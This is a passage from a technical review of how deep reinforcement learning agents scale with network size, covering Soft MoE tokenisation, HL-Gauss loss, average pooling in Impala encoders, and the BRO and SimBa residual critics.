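If three tokens had scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a slot, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The slot receives the weighted average of the tokens, so the slots together hold X̃ = DᵀX.

Each expert then processes its own slots with a dense layer and projects the result back to d numbers. Finally, the layer sends the expert outputs Ỹ back to the positions. The combine weights use the same scores, but now they sum to 1 across the slots for each token:

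C_ij = exp((XΦ)_ij) / Σ_j′ exp((XΦ)_ij′), and Y = CỸ.

The output Y has the same shape as X. The method is called soft because every token contributes to every slot. The older alternative, Top1-MoE, sends each token to a single expert.

### From one expert to eight

Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested two value-based agents: DQN, the 2015 agent that learned Atari games from pixels, and Rainbow, which adds several improvements to it. They trained each on 20 games for 200 million steps with 5 seeds, using 1 to 8 experts. Each expert was as wide as the dense layer it replaced. For comparison, they widened the ordinary agent's dense layer by the same factor.

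In Rainbow, going from 1 expert to 8 raised the score by about 20 per cent, while making the ordinary layer eight times wider lowered it by around 40 per cent. If both designs had started at the same score, about two thirds of the resulting gap would have come from the baseline's decline.

The remaining third is still a real gain, whereas neither design benefited from size in the large MR.Q critics. Rainbow with a single expert already outscored the ordinary agent, so the mixture with 8 experts beat the ordinary agent at its best size by more than the 20 per cent.

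The team checked the result on all 60 games, with an older encoder, and with more frequent updates, but only with 8 experts. The checks support the claim that a mixture of 8 experts beats the baseline, but they can't show that its lead grows with model size.

Top1-MoE helped Rainbow but, unlike the soft version, did not improve further with more experts. It did not help DQN. Penalizing uneven use of the experts did not fix this. A mixture of experts was therefore not enough by itself, and something specific to the soft version seemed to matter.

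In some settings, Soft MoE made no difference. On Atari 100k the variants scored about the same, although gains appeared when the same agents trained for 50 million steps. Soft MoE also made no difference in simulated control tasks with SAC and PPO. Obando-Ceron and colleagues suggested that those tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference, or that mixtures work best after convolutional layers, which the control agents did not have.

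### Smaller experts, same score

One experiment in the same paper cast doubt on whether the extra parameters caused the gain. The team divided each expert's width by the number of experts, so that 8 experts together were only as wide as the original layer. Performance stayed about the same, although it should have dropped if the gain had come from the extra parameters.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues credited much of the benefit to structured sparsity, meaning that the layer is split into separate blocks instead of being fully connected. But a single expert, which has no separate blocks, improved Rainbow too. They suggested that the learned matrix Φ also contributed, and a version with a random Φ did worse.

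A few months later, several members of the team returned to the puzzle in *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL* (Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2024). They changed one component at a time in a Rainbow agent with 4 experts, again using 20 games and 5 seeds.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Give experts whole tokens instead of weighted mixtures | Smaller gain, but still well above the baseline |
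| Give each expert as many slots as there are tokens | Little change |
| Make each expert wider | No collapse |
| Add an extra layer to the ordinary agent | No improvement |
| Remove 2 of the 4 experts during training | No loss |
| Use one wider expert instead of several | About the same score |

The second row concerns whether experts specialise. An expert with few slots has to be selective about what it processes. If that selection matters, removing the limit should lower performance, but it did not. The fourth row concerns the projection inside each expert, which makes the mixture one layer deeper than the ordinary agent.

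The last row is the strongest evidence against the original explanation. A single expert, widened to match the enlarged baseline, scored nearly as well as mixtures of 2, 4 and 8 experts. Adding experts beyond the fourth also helped little. Even a single expert a quarter of the usual width, which had fewer parameters than the ordinary agent, outscored it.

The single expert still used tokens, as the full mixture did. To test tokens without any expert, Sokar and colleagues took a simplified Rainbow, kept the encoder's output as a grid, applied the dense layer to each token, and summed or averaged the results. This alone gave statistically significant improvements in some versions, though the size of the gain depended on the encoder and on whether they summed or averaged.

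Performance also depended on how the tokens were formed. One token per position worked best, and averaging small patches first was nearly as good. Shuffling the encoder's output in a fixed order before cutting it into tokens worked worst. After shuffling, the third number might describe an edge in one token and a moving object in another, so the weights that the tokens share no longer apply to the same feature in each one.

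A single expert with one slot did about as well as a single expert with the usual number of slots, which shows that a good score requires little of the machinery. With only one slot, every combine weight equals 1, so every position gets back the same output. The layer then amounts to a learned weighted average over the grid, followed by an ordinary dense layer. This is close to global average pooling, which weights all positions equally and later outscored the single-expert design.

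The tokenisation result held on all 60 Atari games, with the older encoder, and on Procgen. It did not hold for DQN, where neither one expert nor four clearly helped. Sokar and colleagues note that Rainbow learns a distribution over possible returns, whereas DQN learns a single number, and suggest that tokens may work best when the agent learns a distribution.

Sokar and colleagues say they used the same 20 games as the earlier study, but the lists printed in the two papers have only 9 games in common. The earlier list includes Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, hard games in which many agents score close to zero. If both lists are accurate, the sizes of the gains in the two papers are not directly comparable, which makes the 60-game runs more informative than they might seem.

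### A scaling axis that changed two things

The 2024 comparison used the number of experts on one axis as a measure of network size. Besides growing in different ways, the two designs had different input formats at every size from 1 to 8. One took tokens as input and the other took a flattened list. Any difference in how those formats respond to widening would look like an effect of the experts.

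The formats also grow at very different rates, as a count of their weights shows. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a flattened layer needs h × w × d weights for each unit, while a layer that reads tokens needs only d, because all positions share the same weights. Suppose the grid has 11 × 11 positions and 32 channels, and the layer has 512 units:

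- the flattened layer has 121 × 32 × 512 weights, or about 2 million, and 15.9 million when it is eight times as wide;
- one expert has 32 × 512 = 16,384 input weights, and eight experts have about 131,000.

Each expert's output projection adds about as many weights again, which does not change the conclusion. Obando-Ceron and colleagues widened the baseline to approximately match the mixture's parameters, but by this count the two seem to have had very different numbers of weights in the part of the network that receives the encoder's output. Eight experts had fewer weights there than the ordinary agent at its default width.

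Sokar and Castro then traced the baseline's decline to this layer. They made an entire Rainbow network four times as wide, and in another network widened only the first dense layer until the parameter counts matched. The two performed almost identically, and both did worse than the default network. Most of the dormant neurons in the enlarged network were also in the dense layer, with few in the encoder. Applying pruning methods to that layer alone gave better performance than applying them to the whole network.

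These results leave the main observation intact but change its explanation. Across four widths from 1 to 8 times the default, scores tended to rise with width in agents with a single tokenised expert, but not in the ordinary agent. The effect of scale therefore depends on the choice between tokens and flattening. A researcher who accepted the original explanation might have worked on better routing between experts, which turned out to contribute little.

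The source of the 20 per cent rise from 1 expert to 8 is less clear. Eight narrow experts did as well as eight wide ones, and one wide expert did about as well as eight, which suggests that neither width nor multiple experts is necessary. Perhaps either one is enough to produce the gain. Some of these "equal" results may also hide moderate differences, since each rests on 5 seeds per game and failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than measuring one.

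### A loss function whose benefit stayed constant

In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) repeated the same experiment with a different loss function for training the critic. They kept the Soft MoE version of DQN, the 20 games, the 5 seeds, and the expert counts of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

DQN normally minimises the squared difference between the critic's estimate and the TD target. The replacement, HL-Gauss, turns the problem into classification. It divides the range of possible values into bins and draws a bell curve around the target. The area of the curve inside each bin becomes that bin's target probability:

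p_i = F(z_i + ς/2) − F(z_i − ς/2),

where z_i is the centre of the bin, ς its width, and F the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. The critic learns to predict these probabilities, and its estimate is their mean.

For example, suppose the target is 11.8, the bins are one unit wide, and the standard deviation is the recommended 0.75 bins. The bin centred on 12 gets about 48 per cent of the probability, the one on 11 gets 30, and the one on 13 gets 16. Most of the rest goes to 10 and 14. A small error in the target moves some probability between neighbouring bins but leaves the shape much the same.

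The HL-Gauss loss raised the score by about 30 per cent, and Farebrother and colleagues describe the improvement as a constant factor that did not depend on the number of experts. With one expert, HL-Gauss beat the squared-error version with any number of experts up to eight, so changing the loss function helped more than adding experts.

A constant factor between two agents' scores still produces a small interaction when the difference is measured in points. If adding experts raised the squared-error agent's score from 1.0 to 1.2, and the other agent always scored 1.3 times as much, the other agent would rise from 1.3 to 1.56 and the gap would grow from 0.30 to 0.36. That growth would not justify saying that the design unlocks scaling.

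The factor may be constant because the loss addresses a problem unrelated to the layer's width. Atari experiments usually include a 25 per cent chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, which makes the targets noisier. When the researchers turned this off, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally in ordinary DQN agents.

In a different experiment, the benefit of HL-Gauss over squared error did grow with model size. Farebrother and colleagues trained each agent on 63 variants of the game Asteroids and enlarged the encoder from at most 2 million parameters to 44 million. Beyond a medium-sized encoder, the HL-Gauss agents improved slightly while the squared-error agents became much worse, so the gap again widened mostly because the baseline got worse.

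When they trained on recordings of 40 games, however, squared error levelled off while HL-Gauss kept improving up to 80 million parameters, so the gap between them widened. The benefit of HL-Gauss therefore grew with size when the team enlarged the encoder and trained on many games or variants at once, but not when they added experts.

### Mixtures with many tasks

Most tests of mixtures beyond single Atari games involve several tasks, where the reason for using experts is more obvious. If two tasks push the same weights in opposite directions, separate experts can let each task use different weights.

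Willi, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Experts in a Mixture of RL settings*, trained PPO agents with three experts on three miniature Atari games, using 10 seeds. They treated the entire state as one token, so the mixtures could not benefit from dividing up the image. When agents learned each game separately, the mixtures brought no significant improvement across all games. This fits the tokenisation explanation, although the algorithm and the games also differed.

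When agents learned the three games one after another and the researchers assigned one expert to each game, every type of mixture beat the baseline. When agents learned all three games together, only the type with a full network for each expert did. With one expert assigned to each game, that type is three separate networks, so its success mainly shows that sharing weights between games hurts performance.

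Parameter count can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a specialised design look better than it is. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) examined specialised designs for Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, including a mixture of experts called MOORE. These designs tend to be larger than the simple networks they are compared with. They therefore widened a plain network with three hidden layers until it had at most as many parameters as each specialised design. On sets of 10 and 50 tasks, with 10 seeds, the plain network matched or beat them all.

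In McLean and colleagues' Meta-World experiments, the gain came from the extra parameters rather than the experts, whereas in Atari extra parameters made the plain network worse. This difference may arise because Meta-World agents receive a short list of measurements instead of an image, so their networks have no large flattened grid to widen. The number of tasks may matter too, since McLean and colleagues found signs of plasticity loss in large networks trained on few tasks but not in similar networks trained on more. They also used some common settings for all designs that differed from those in the original MOORE work, which may have put MOORE at a disadvantage.

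The strongest later support for adding experts comes from agents that learn from recorded data. In *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict actions from past trajectories on up to 160 control tasks. On all 160 tasks, the version without experts scored 61.5 with 1.5 million parameters and 71.7 with 173 million, but enlarging it beyond 20 million brought no meaningful improvement. Because its performance levelled off without collapsing, it is a fairer baseline than the widened Atari agents.

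Adding 40 experts and training everything together improved the score only marginally. Training in three stages produced larger gains. The team first trained the shared network on all tasks, then each expert on its own group of tasks, and finally the router that weights the experts. With this procedure, scores kept rising as the number of experts increased.

Adding experts again changes both the number of parameters and the number of tasks each expert must learn. With 160 tasks, going from 10 experts to 40 quadruples the expert parameters and cuts the average group from 16 tasks to 4. Kong and colleagues intended both effects, and someone who wants a better agent need not separate them. But the result does not show that extra expert parameters would help if each expert still had to learn the same number of tasks.

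Mixtures of experts can also lose the ability to learn. In the original Atari work, agents with experts had almost no dormant neurons, and their updates could change the network's outputs in more independent directions than the ordinary agent's could. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *SPHERE* that the number of these directions fell when PPO agents with mixtures learned a series of humanoid-robot tasks. These agents also succeeded less often than agents that learned each task from scratch.

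Their remedy is a penalty on overlap between the experts' features. It raised the average success rate on the humanoid tasks from 0.36 to 0.54 and more than doubled it on a series of Meta-World tasks. Applying the penalty within each expert separately raised the rate on the humanoid tasks to only 0.40, which suggests that much of the problem was experts duplicating one another. Sokar and colleagues had seen similar redundancy in Atari when they removed half the experts without hurting performance. All the mixtures with the penalty had 10 experts, with 2 active for each input, so it is still unclear whether preventing duplication would make additional experts more useful.

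## Average pooling instead of flattening in image encoders

The tokenisation experiments traced the trouble with wide Atari agents to flattening, which turns the encoder's grid into one long list. A simpler remedy is average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole grid and leaves one number per channel. Two teams published this idea in the spring of 2025, one testing mainly on Procgen and the other on Atari. Both reported that pooling lets agents make better use of larger networks, but they enlarged different parts of the network.

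### From a grid to a short vector

Both teams started from the Impala encoder, a 15-layer convolutional network introduced in 2018. Each of its three stages applies a convolution, halves the height and width of the grid by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood, and applies two residual blocks. A Procgen screen of 64 × 64 pixels shrinks to 32 × 32 positions, then 16 × 16, then 8 × 8. At width factor 1, the stages have 16, 32 and 32 channels, and a width factor of 2 doubles each number.

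At width 2, the final grid has 64 positions with 64 channels each. Impala flattens it into a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes this to a linear layer with 256 units. That layer has 1,048,832 parameters (4,096 × 256 weights plus 256 biases), about 73 per cent of the agent's 1,441,680.

Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, added one step before the linear layer. Global average pooling replaces each channel c by its mean over the grid,

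g_c = (1 / (H × W)) · Σ_i Σ_j F_ijc,

where F_ijc is the value of channel c at position (i, j), and H and W are the height and width of the grid. The linear layer now receives 64 numbers instead of 4,096 and needs 16,640 parameters. The whole agent has 409,488, with the convolutional layers unchanged. The team found the idea by accident. A programming mistake in a pruning experiment had removed nearly all the weights of this one layer, and the agent still played well.

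Average pooling discards information about position. Suppose a channel detects enemies, and outputs 8 at the enemy's position and 0 at the other 63 positions. Its average is 0.125 wherever the enemy is. Flattening puts the 8 in a different place in the vector for each enemy position, so the next layer can respond differently to each position, but it also has to learn about each one separately. Pooling still keeps some information about position, because a convolution can detect the edge of the screen, and a channel can learn to detect an arrangement such as an enemy just to the left of the agent.

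### Sixteen games and a 17 per cent lead

The main experiment used PPO agents on all 16 Procgen games, with 5 seeds and widths of 1 to 3 for Impala and 1 to 4 for Impoola. The agents trained on 200 easy levels of each game for 25 million steps and were then tested on levels drawn from the full range, nearly all of them new to the agents. The largest Impoola had an interquartile mean (IQM) 17 per cent higher than Impala's, with 35 per cent fewer parameters.

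According to labels in the journal version's main chart, these percentages compare Impoola at width 4 with Impala at width 3. The 17 per cent therefore includes any gain from the extra width. The chart also plots scores for both designs at matching widths, but without printing the values, and Trumpp and colleagues report neither the gap at each width nor a test of whether it changes. Their result supports the claim that pooling beats flattening on these games, but doesn't establish whether the lead grows with width.

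The paper's other comparisons of Impala with Impoola used only width 2. In the easy setting, Impala nearly matched Impoola on the training levels but fell behind on new ones. In the hard setting, with 1,000 training levels and 100 million steps, Impala was behind on both. With unlimited training levels, Impala's score again dropped more than Impoola's between the easy and hard settings. The benefit of pooling seems to grow with task difficulty, which is a different claim from growth with network size.

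### Matching by width, parameters or compute

The layer sizes that Trumpp and colleagues list are enough to calculate how many multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition) each network performs at every width. The counts below are for a single 64 × 64 image.

| Width | Impala parameters | Impoola parameters | Impala multiply-adds | Impoola multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 626,256 | 110,160 | 30.8M | 30.3M |
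| 2 | 1,441,680 | 409,488 | 118.3M | 117.2M |
| 3 | 2,450,640 | 902,352 | 262.3M | 260.8M |
| 4 | 3,653,136 | 1,588,752 | 463.0M | 461.0M |

Comparing the two designs at equal width also compares them at nearly equal compute, because convolutions account for nearly all the arithmetic in both. A convolution reuses its weights at every position, whereas the linear layer uses each of its weights only once per image.

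Matching by parameters gives a very different pairing: Impala at width 2 is closest to Impoola at width 4, which needs about 3.9 times as much arithmetic. The published comparison falls between matching by parameters and matching by arithmetic, since the larger Impoola has 35 per cent fewer parameters than Impala at width 3 but uses 76 per cent more multiply-adds. Which difference matters more depends on whether the main constraint is memory for storing weights or the cost of training time.

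The choice of which networks to compare can also change the apparent trend. Suppose, using invented scores, that Impala scored 0.40, 0.44 and 0.46 at widths 1 to 3, and Impoola scored 0.46, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54 at widths 1 to 4. At equal width the gap is always 0.06, so the benefit does not change with scale. Comparing the largest network of each design still gives Impoola a lead of 17 per cent (0.54 against 0.46). At equal parameter counts, Impala at widths 1 and 2 would be compared with Impoola at widths of about 2.5 and 3.8. Interpolating between Impoola's scores, the gap would narrow slightly, from about 0.11 to 0.10.

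The parameter counts give no strong reason to expect the gap to widen, either. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters in the convolutions but only doubles those in Impala's linear layer, which always has 256 outputs, so the layer's share of the parameters falls from 84 per cent at width 1 to 57 per cent at width 4. If the uneven distribution of weights harms Impala, as Trumpp and colleagues suspect, widening the encoder should reduce the harm.

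### A learning rate that rises with width

Trumpp and colleagues tried five learning rates for each encoder at width 2, and 0.00035 worked best for both PPO agents. That makes the comparison at width 2 fairer than one that relies on default settings. For other widths τ they give the rule

η(τ) = η(2) × τ / 2,

where η is the learning rate. As printed, it sets the rate to 0.000175 at width 1 and 0.0007 at width 4.

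Earlier work on the same encoder and benchmark instead lowered the learning rate as the network widened. When Cobbe and colleagues multiplied the channels by k, they divided the learning rate by √k to match the smaller initial weights of wider layers. Starting from 0.00035 at width 2, their rule would give about 0.00025 at width 4, roughly a third of the rate from the printed formula. The value-based agents in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* also did best with lower learning rates as they grew.

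The formula could be a misprint for 2/τ, though the team's 2026 follow-up repeats it. Both papers either report that the rule gave consistent results or follow it for that reason. The first paper credits the rule to a pruning study, *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro, 2024).

If the team did raise the learning rate with width, this may have put Impala at a disadvantage. As in the large MR.Q networks, a unit with more inputs can shift further in one update. At width 3, each unit in Impala's linear layer has 6,144 inputs, compared with 96 in Impoola, so its output can shift up to 64 times as far. A rate that is too high should therefore disturb Impala first. But the ratio is also 64 at width 2, where both designs worked best with the same rate. Tuning the rate separately for each design at width 3 would show whether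 Impala was at a disadvantage.

### Games in which the view follows the agent

In four of the 16 games (Coinrun, Ninja, Jumper and Caveflyer), the view moves with the agent, which stays at the centre of the image. Each position on the screen therefore corresponds to a fixed position relative to the agent. For instance, a gap in the floor just right of centre is always just ahead of the agent. Impala's linear layer has separate weights for each position, so it can use this directly.

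Impala was often competitive with Impoola in these games. On easy levels, it did better in Coinrun and Ninja, especially early in training, but had no advantage in Caveflyer. On hard levels, its early lead faded. The March 2025 preprint describes Impoola's final scores on hard levels as higher, while the journal version describes them as comparable. An average over all 16 games hides this difference, and a benchmark made up mostly of agent-centred games might show little benefit from pooling.

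To measure how much an agent depends on position, the team moved the fish in images from the game Bigfish by up to 8 pixels while leaving the background in place. They added up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 15 actions. Impala's action probabilities changed a lot, and Impoola's changed much less. The team ran this test only on Bigfish, which does not centre the view on the agent.

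Two variants help to separate the effect of position from the effect of having fewer weights. The team tested them at width 2 on 10 games:

- A depthwise convolution also reduces each channel to one number, but with learned weights for each position instead of a plain average. The linear layer is as small as Impoola's. This variant did much worse than the pooled networks and was highly sensitive to position.
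- Averaging within each quarter of the grid keeps four numbers per channel, and so a rough idea of position. This variant matched Impala in agent-centred games and beat it in the others, though it fell short of Impoola there.

A small linear layer is therefore not enough, and the averaging itself seems to matter. Since both tests used a single width, they can't show whether insensitivity to position becomes more valuable as the network grows.

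### Image resolution as a scale axis

Scale can also be varied through image size. Doubling the height and width of the image quadruples the number of positions in the final grid, which quadruples the size of Impala's linear layer but leaves Impoola's parameter count unchanged. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) trained both designs on images of 48, 64, 80, 96 and 112 pixels a side. Larger images showed the same part of the game in more detail. With three widths (2, 3 and 4), 16 games and 5 seeds, the main comparison on easy levels alone took 2,400 training runs. The whole study used more than 20,000 GPU-hours.

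Impoola's test score rose with resolution at all three widths. Impala's score rose modestly from 64 to 80 pixels, except at width 2, and fell at higher resolutions. Between 80 and 112 pixels, the gap widened at all three widths because Impoola improved and Impala got worse. This consistency is better evidence of an interaction than a result from a single pair of sizes. Trumpp and colleagues do not report a separate test of whether the gap changed.

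Impoola's best score was 0.674, at width 4 and 112 pixels, which is 28 per cent higher than Impala's best score of 0.527, at width 4 and 80 pixels. Comparing each design at its own best width and resolution prevents Impala's decline at high resolution from exaggerating Impoola's advantage.

But the two best agents differ in size and compute. Calculated from the layer sizes, Impala's best network has about 4.8 million parameters and Impoola's has 1.6 million. Impoola's needs nearly twice as many multiply-adds per image because it processes almost twice as many pixels. Giving Impala the larger images would have equalised the compute but lowered its score. Impala might have used the extra compute better in a wider network, since its best result came at the largest width tested. Impoola's best result came at the largest width and the highest resolution, so the study may not have reached either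 design's limit.

Much of Impoola's lead over Impala existed before any scaling. Impoola's best score was about 18 per cent higher than its score at width 2 and 64 pixels, so it scored roughly 0.57 at that size. That is already higher than Impala's best score at any size, and scaling then added about 0.10.

Replacing flattening with pooling saved no measurable training time or memory at any width or resolution, because the convolutions determine the compute in both designs. Matching the designs by width and resolution therefore again matches them by compute. Raising the resolution from 64 to 112 pixels made training take about 2.7 times as long, from under two hours to about five at width 3.

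Higher resolution helped most in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball, Starpilot, Maze and Heist. It helped little in Coinrun, Chaser and Jumper. In Ninja, one of the agent-centred games, Impoola eventually pulled ahead at higher resolution. The team also trained Impoola at width 2 on hard Starpilot levels with images of up to 256 pixels a side, and its score peaked at 224 pixels.

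### Other ways to help Impala

Impala's trouble with larger images can be solved without pooling. At width 3, Trumpp and colleagues changed one part of the encoder at a time and compared results on images of 64 and 96 pixels.

| Change to Impala | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add a fourth stage, making 20 layers | Best of the changes, with a clear gain from higher resolution |
| Cut the linear layer from 256 outputs to 50 | Lower scores on practice levels, higher scores on new ones |
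| Cut to 50 outputs, then add layer normalisation and a tanh activation | Better still on new levels |
| Shrink the image more in the first stage | Modest gain from higher resolution |
| Use larger filters in every convolution | Worse at 64 pixels, no benefit at 96 |

Adding a fourth stage to Impala halves the height and width of the grid again, which cuts the linear layer to about a quarter of its original size. Reducing the linear layer's outputs to 50 instead cuts it to about a fifth. Each change closed part of the gap to Impoola, although Impoola still scored highest. Impoola's 28 per cent lead is over the original Impala and would have been smaller over either modified version.

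The fourth stage and the larger filters also let each position in the final grid draw on a larger area of the image. This is unlikely to explain the gain by itself, because larger filters did not help and each final position in the original encoder could already draw on an area 141 pixels across, wider than the largest image in the main comparison.

The results also differed on hard levels, where the team trained both designs at widths 2 and 3 on images of 64 and 96 pixels for 100 million steps. The paper gives the number of practice levels as 500 in one place and 1,000 in another. This time, higher resolution clearly helped Impala as well as Impoola, though Impala still lost more when it moved from practice levels to new ones. On easy levels, both designs scored around 0.9 on the practice levels in most settings, which left little room for improvement there.

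The results on hard levels weaken the simplest explanation of Impala's decline, which is that its linear layer grows with resolution. The layer grows by the same amount on easy and hard levels, but Impala's score fell at high resolution only on easy ones. Its share of dormant neurons also rose with resolution on easy levels and fell slightly on hard ones. A large flattened layer may be most harmful when the agent trains on only a few easy levels and can memorise them. Cutting the layer to 50 outputs raised scores on new levels but lowered them on practice levels, which is consistent with this explanation.

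### The parallel test on Atari

Sokar and Castro independently arrived at the same remedy in May 2025. They trained Rainbow agents on 20 Atari games for 200 million steps with 5 seeds, setting the first dense layer after the encoder to 1, 2, 4 and 8 times its default width of 512 units. Pooling significantly improved performance across these widths, while widening the layer without pooling lowered the agent's score. The gap therefore grew partly because the ordinary agent got worse. Some of that decline may come from hyperparameters that suit the small network, since they kept the defaults at every width.

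Sokar and Castro call the connection between the encoder and the dense layers the bottleneck, and argue that it should be small and well structured in large agents. To test whether the quality of the features also matters, they added residual blocks to the encoder of an agent with an enlarged dense layer. Its score rose sharply without pooling. Adding a fourth stage to Impala similarly helped on Procgen.

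Widening the ordinary agent hurt it on Atari, but widening Impala helped it on Procgen. This may be partly because the experiments widened different parts of the network. Sokar and Castro's main experiments widened the dense layer and left the encoder alone, so the flattened layer made up a growing share of the network. Trumpp and colleagues widened the encoder and kept the linear layer at 256 outputs, so the share of this layer, which both teams blame, fell. Differences in games and algorithms may also contribute, since Rainbow is value-based and PPO is not.

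On Atari, widening the dense layer slows the flattened agent, and pooling avoids most of that slowdown. Sokar and Castro measured GPU-hours per game and found pooling the fastest and highest-scoring of the methods they compared. At equal dense-layer width, the pooled agent scores higher, has fewer parameters and runs faster than the flattened one.

The lead held in several further tests:

- On all 60 Atari games, pooling again improved the score.
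- When agents made more updates per step of play, which often harms them, pooled agents stayed well ahead.
- With an extra dense layer, the ordinary agent got worse, and widening it as well made it worse still. The pooled agent kept its performance.
- Pooling also improved enlarged agents on Procgen, with Rainbow, and on Atari 100k, with a version of Rainbow tuned for short training.

Pooling outscored pruning, static and dynamic sparsity, a single tokenised expert, weight decay and layer normalisation in these Atari agents. The 2024 pruning study reported that the gains from pruning grow in proportion to network size. But Trumpp and colleagues found no gain from pruning Impala at width 2 when they used PPO on Procgen. They suggest this is because of the change of algorithm or the short training time. Soft MoE helped in their test, though less than pooling.

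Pooling in an older, smaller encoder with only three convolutional layers improved Sokar and Castro's Atari agents but not Trumpp and colleagues' Procgen agents. It cut the Procgen network at width 2 from 342,448 parameters to 96,688, and Trumpp and colleagues suspect that this left the network too small. They call the result inconclusive because this encoder performed poorly on Procgen with or without pooling. If their suspicion is right, pooling helps only when the encoder is deep enough, but neither team has measured how its benefit depends on depth.

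## Normalised residual networks for continuous control

Agents that control simulated robots from joint angles and velocities have no image grid to flatten or pool, yet their plain networks also tend to perform worse as they get larger. Starting in 2024, several teams replaced these networks with normalised residual ones and reported that scores rose with size. But a 2026 study with much more data found that one kind of normalisation lowered scores, especially in the smallest networks.

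### BRO and the larger critic

Most of these agents build on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains the actor both to earn reward and to keep its choices varied. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues enlarged SAC's critic to about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size, in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024). They tested the resulting agent, BRO, on 40 control tasks with 10 seeds and a million steps per run.

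BRO's network, BroNet, starts with a dense layer, layer normalisation and ReLU. Two residual blocks follow, each with two dense layers and normalisation after each layer. Unlike SAC, BRO trains with weight decay, periodically resets all the weights, learns a distribution of returns, and favours actions that might turn out better than expected. It also drops clipped double Q-learning, a common safeguard in which two critics estimate each value and the agent uses the lower estimate.

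Nauman and colleagues compared three critic networks at several sizes: BroNet, a plain network, and a residual network with spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch its input. BroNet scaled best. The differences were largest on the dog tasks, where BroNet scored 763.5, the plain network 167 and the spectrally normalised network 73.5. The plain critic's average value estimate on these tasks was about 120,000. Rewards were at most 1 per step, so with a typical discount factor γ of 0.99, the true value could not be much above 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

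But BroNet did poorly when the team put it into standard SAC, so its benefit depended on the rest of the agent. A comparison inside BRO therefore does not show how much the network would help in other agents.

BRO's scores also levelled off at a critic size of about 5 million parameters, in tests of five sizes from 0.55 to 26 million. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since BRO reached over 85 per cent of the maximum score on the DeepMind tasks and over 90 per cent success on the other two sets of tasks.

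Several of BRO's other components became less useful as the critic grew. Smaller training batches, learning a distribution of returns, and optimistic exploration raised scores at 1.05 and 4.92 million parameters but not at 26.3 million. Nauman and colleagues suggest that a large network has less need for the assumptions built into such techniques. The score ceiling could also explain this pattern. Either way, testing these techniques only on small critics would overestimate their value in large ones.

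### The SimBa block

In *SimBa* (2024), Lee, Hwang and colleagues tried to make large networks work by changing only the architecture. A SimBa network processes an observation in four steps.

It first normalises each input using a running mean μ and variance σ² from the agent's experience so far:

ō = (o − μ) / √(σ² + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a joint angle has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a velocity has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10. Readings of 1 and 12 then become 2 and 1, so the velocity no longer dominates just because its units are larger.

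A linear layer turns the normalised inputs into a vector of width d, which passes through a stack of residual blocks. Each block computes

x_next = x + MLP(LayerNorm(x)).

The MLP has two dense layers with a ReLU between them. The first expands the vector to four times its width and the second shrinks it back, so a block of width d has 2 × d × 4d = 8d² weights. By default, the critic has two blocks of width 512, which together have about 4.2 million weights. The actor has one block of width 128, which has about 0.13 million.

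After the last block, the network applies layer normalisation once more, and a final linear layer outputs the action or the value estimate.

The shortcut starts before normalisation, as in the pre-layer blocks of Ma and colleagues. BroNet does not normalise its inputs, has no normalisation before the output layer, and places non-linear steps on the main path.

### SimBa against plain networks

The first scaling test used three humanoid tasks. Lee and colleagues widened both the actor and the critic, taking the agent from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters. The plain network's score fell with size while SimBa's rose, so the growing gap reflects a real gain for SimBa as well as the plain network's decline. Lee and colleagues plot the scores at each size but do not list the values, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed to the gap. The range of sizes also matters, because Ma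 and colleagues later found that SimBa networks without pruning performed best at about 17 million parameters and got worse beyond that.

A second test widened only the critic and covered all seven dog and humanoid tasks with 5 seeds. Every network received the same input normalisation. The plain network again failed to improve with a wider critic, while the spectral network, BroNet and SimBa all improved, SimBa the most. BroNet worked here with SAC, although it had done poorly with SAC in the BRO experiments. The input normalisation may have helped. The *SimBa* settings also switch off clipped double Q-learning on these tasks, and this may have helped too, since switching it off was one of the most valuable changes in BRO.

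SimBa's lead over BroNet fits the argument for starting a shortcut before normalisation, but the two networks differ in several ways and the test changed width, not depth. In a separate comparison with 5 seeds, Lee and colleagues found that widening the critic generally helped more than deepening it. Enlarging the actor tended to lower scores, as it sometimes did in BRO. Because the first test widened both the actor and the critic, it may understate how much SimBa gains from a larger critic.

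The benefit at a single model size varies greatly between tasks. The table compares SimBa at its default size (10 seeds) with an ordinary SAC agent (5 seeds).

| Task | SimBa | SAC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog Walk | 917 | 38 | 879 |
| Dog Run | 545 | 37 | 508 |
| Humanoid Walk | 668 | 274 | 395 |
| Humanoid Run | 182 | 117 | 65 |
| Mean of all seven hard tasks | 706 | 136 | 570 |

Ma and colleagues tested their six designs on two tasks, Dog Run and Humanoid Run. SimBa's lead is nearly eight times as large on Dog Run as on Humanoid Run, so an average over the two could mostly reflect Dog Run. Averaging over more tasks does not always prevent this. On the 20 easier tasks, SimBa's average lead is 144 points, and two tasks with a four-legged robot account for more than half of it.

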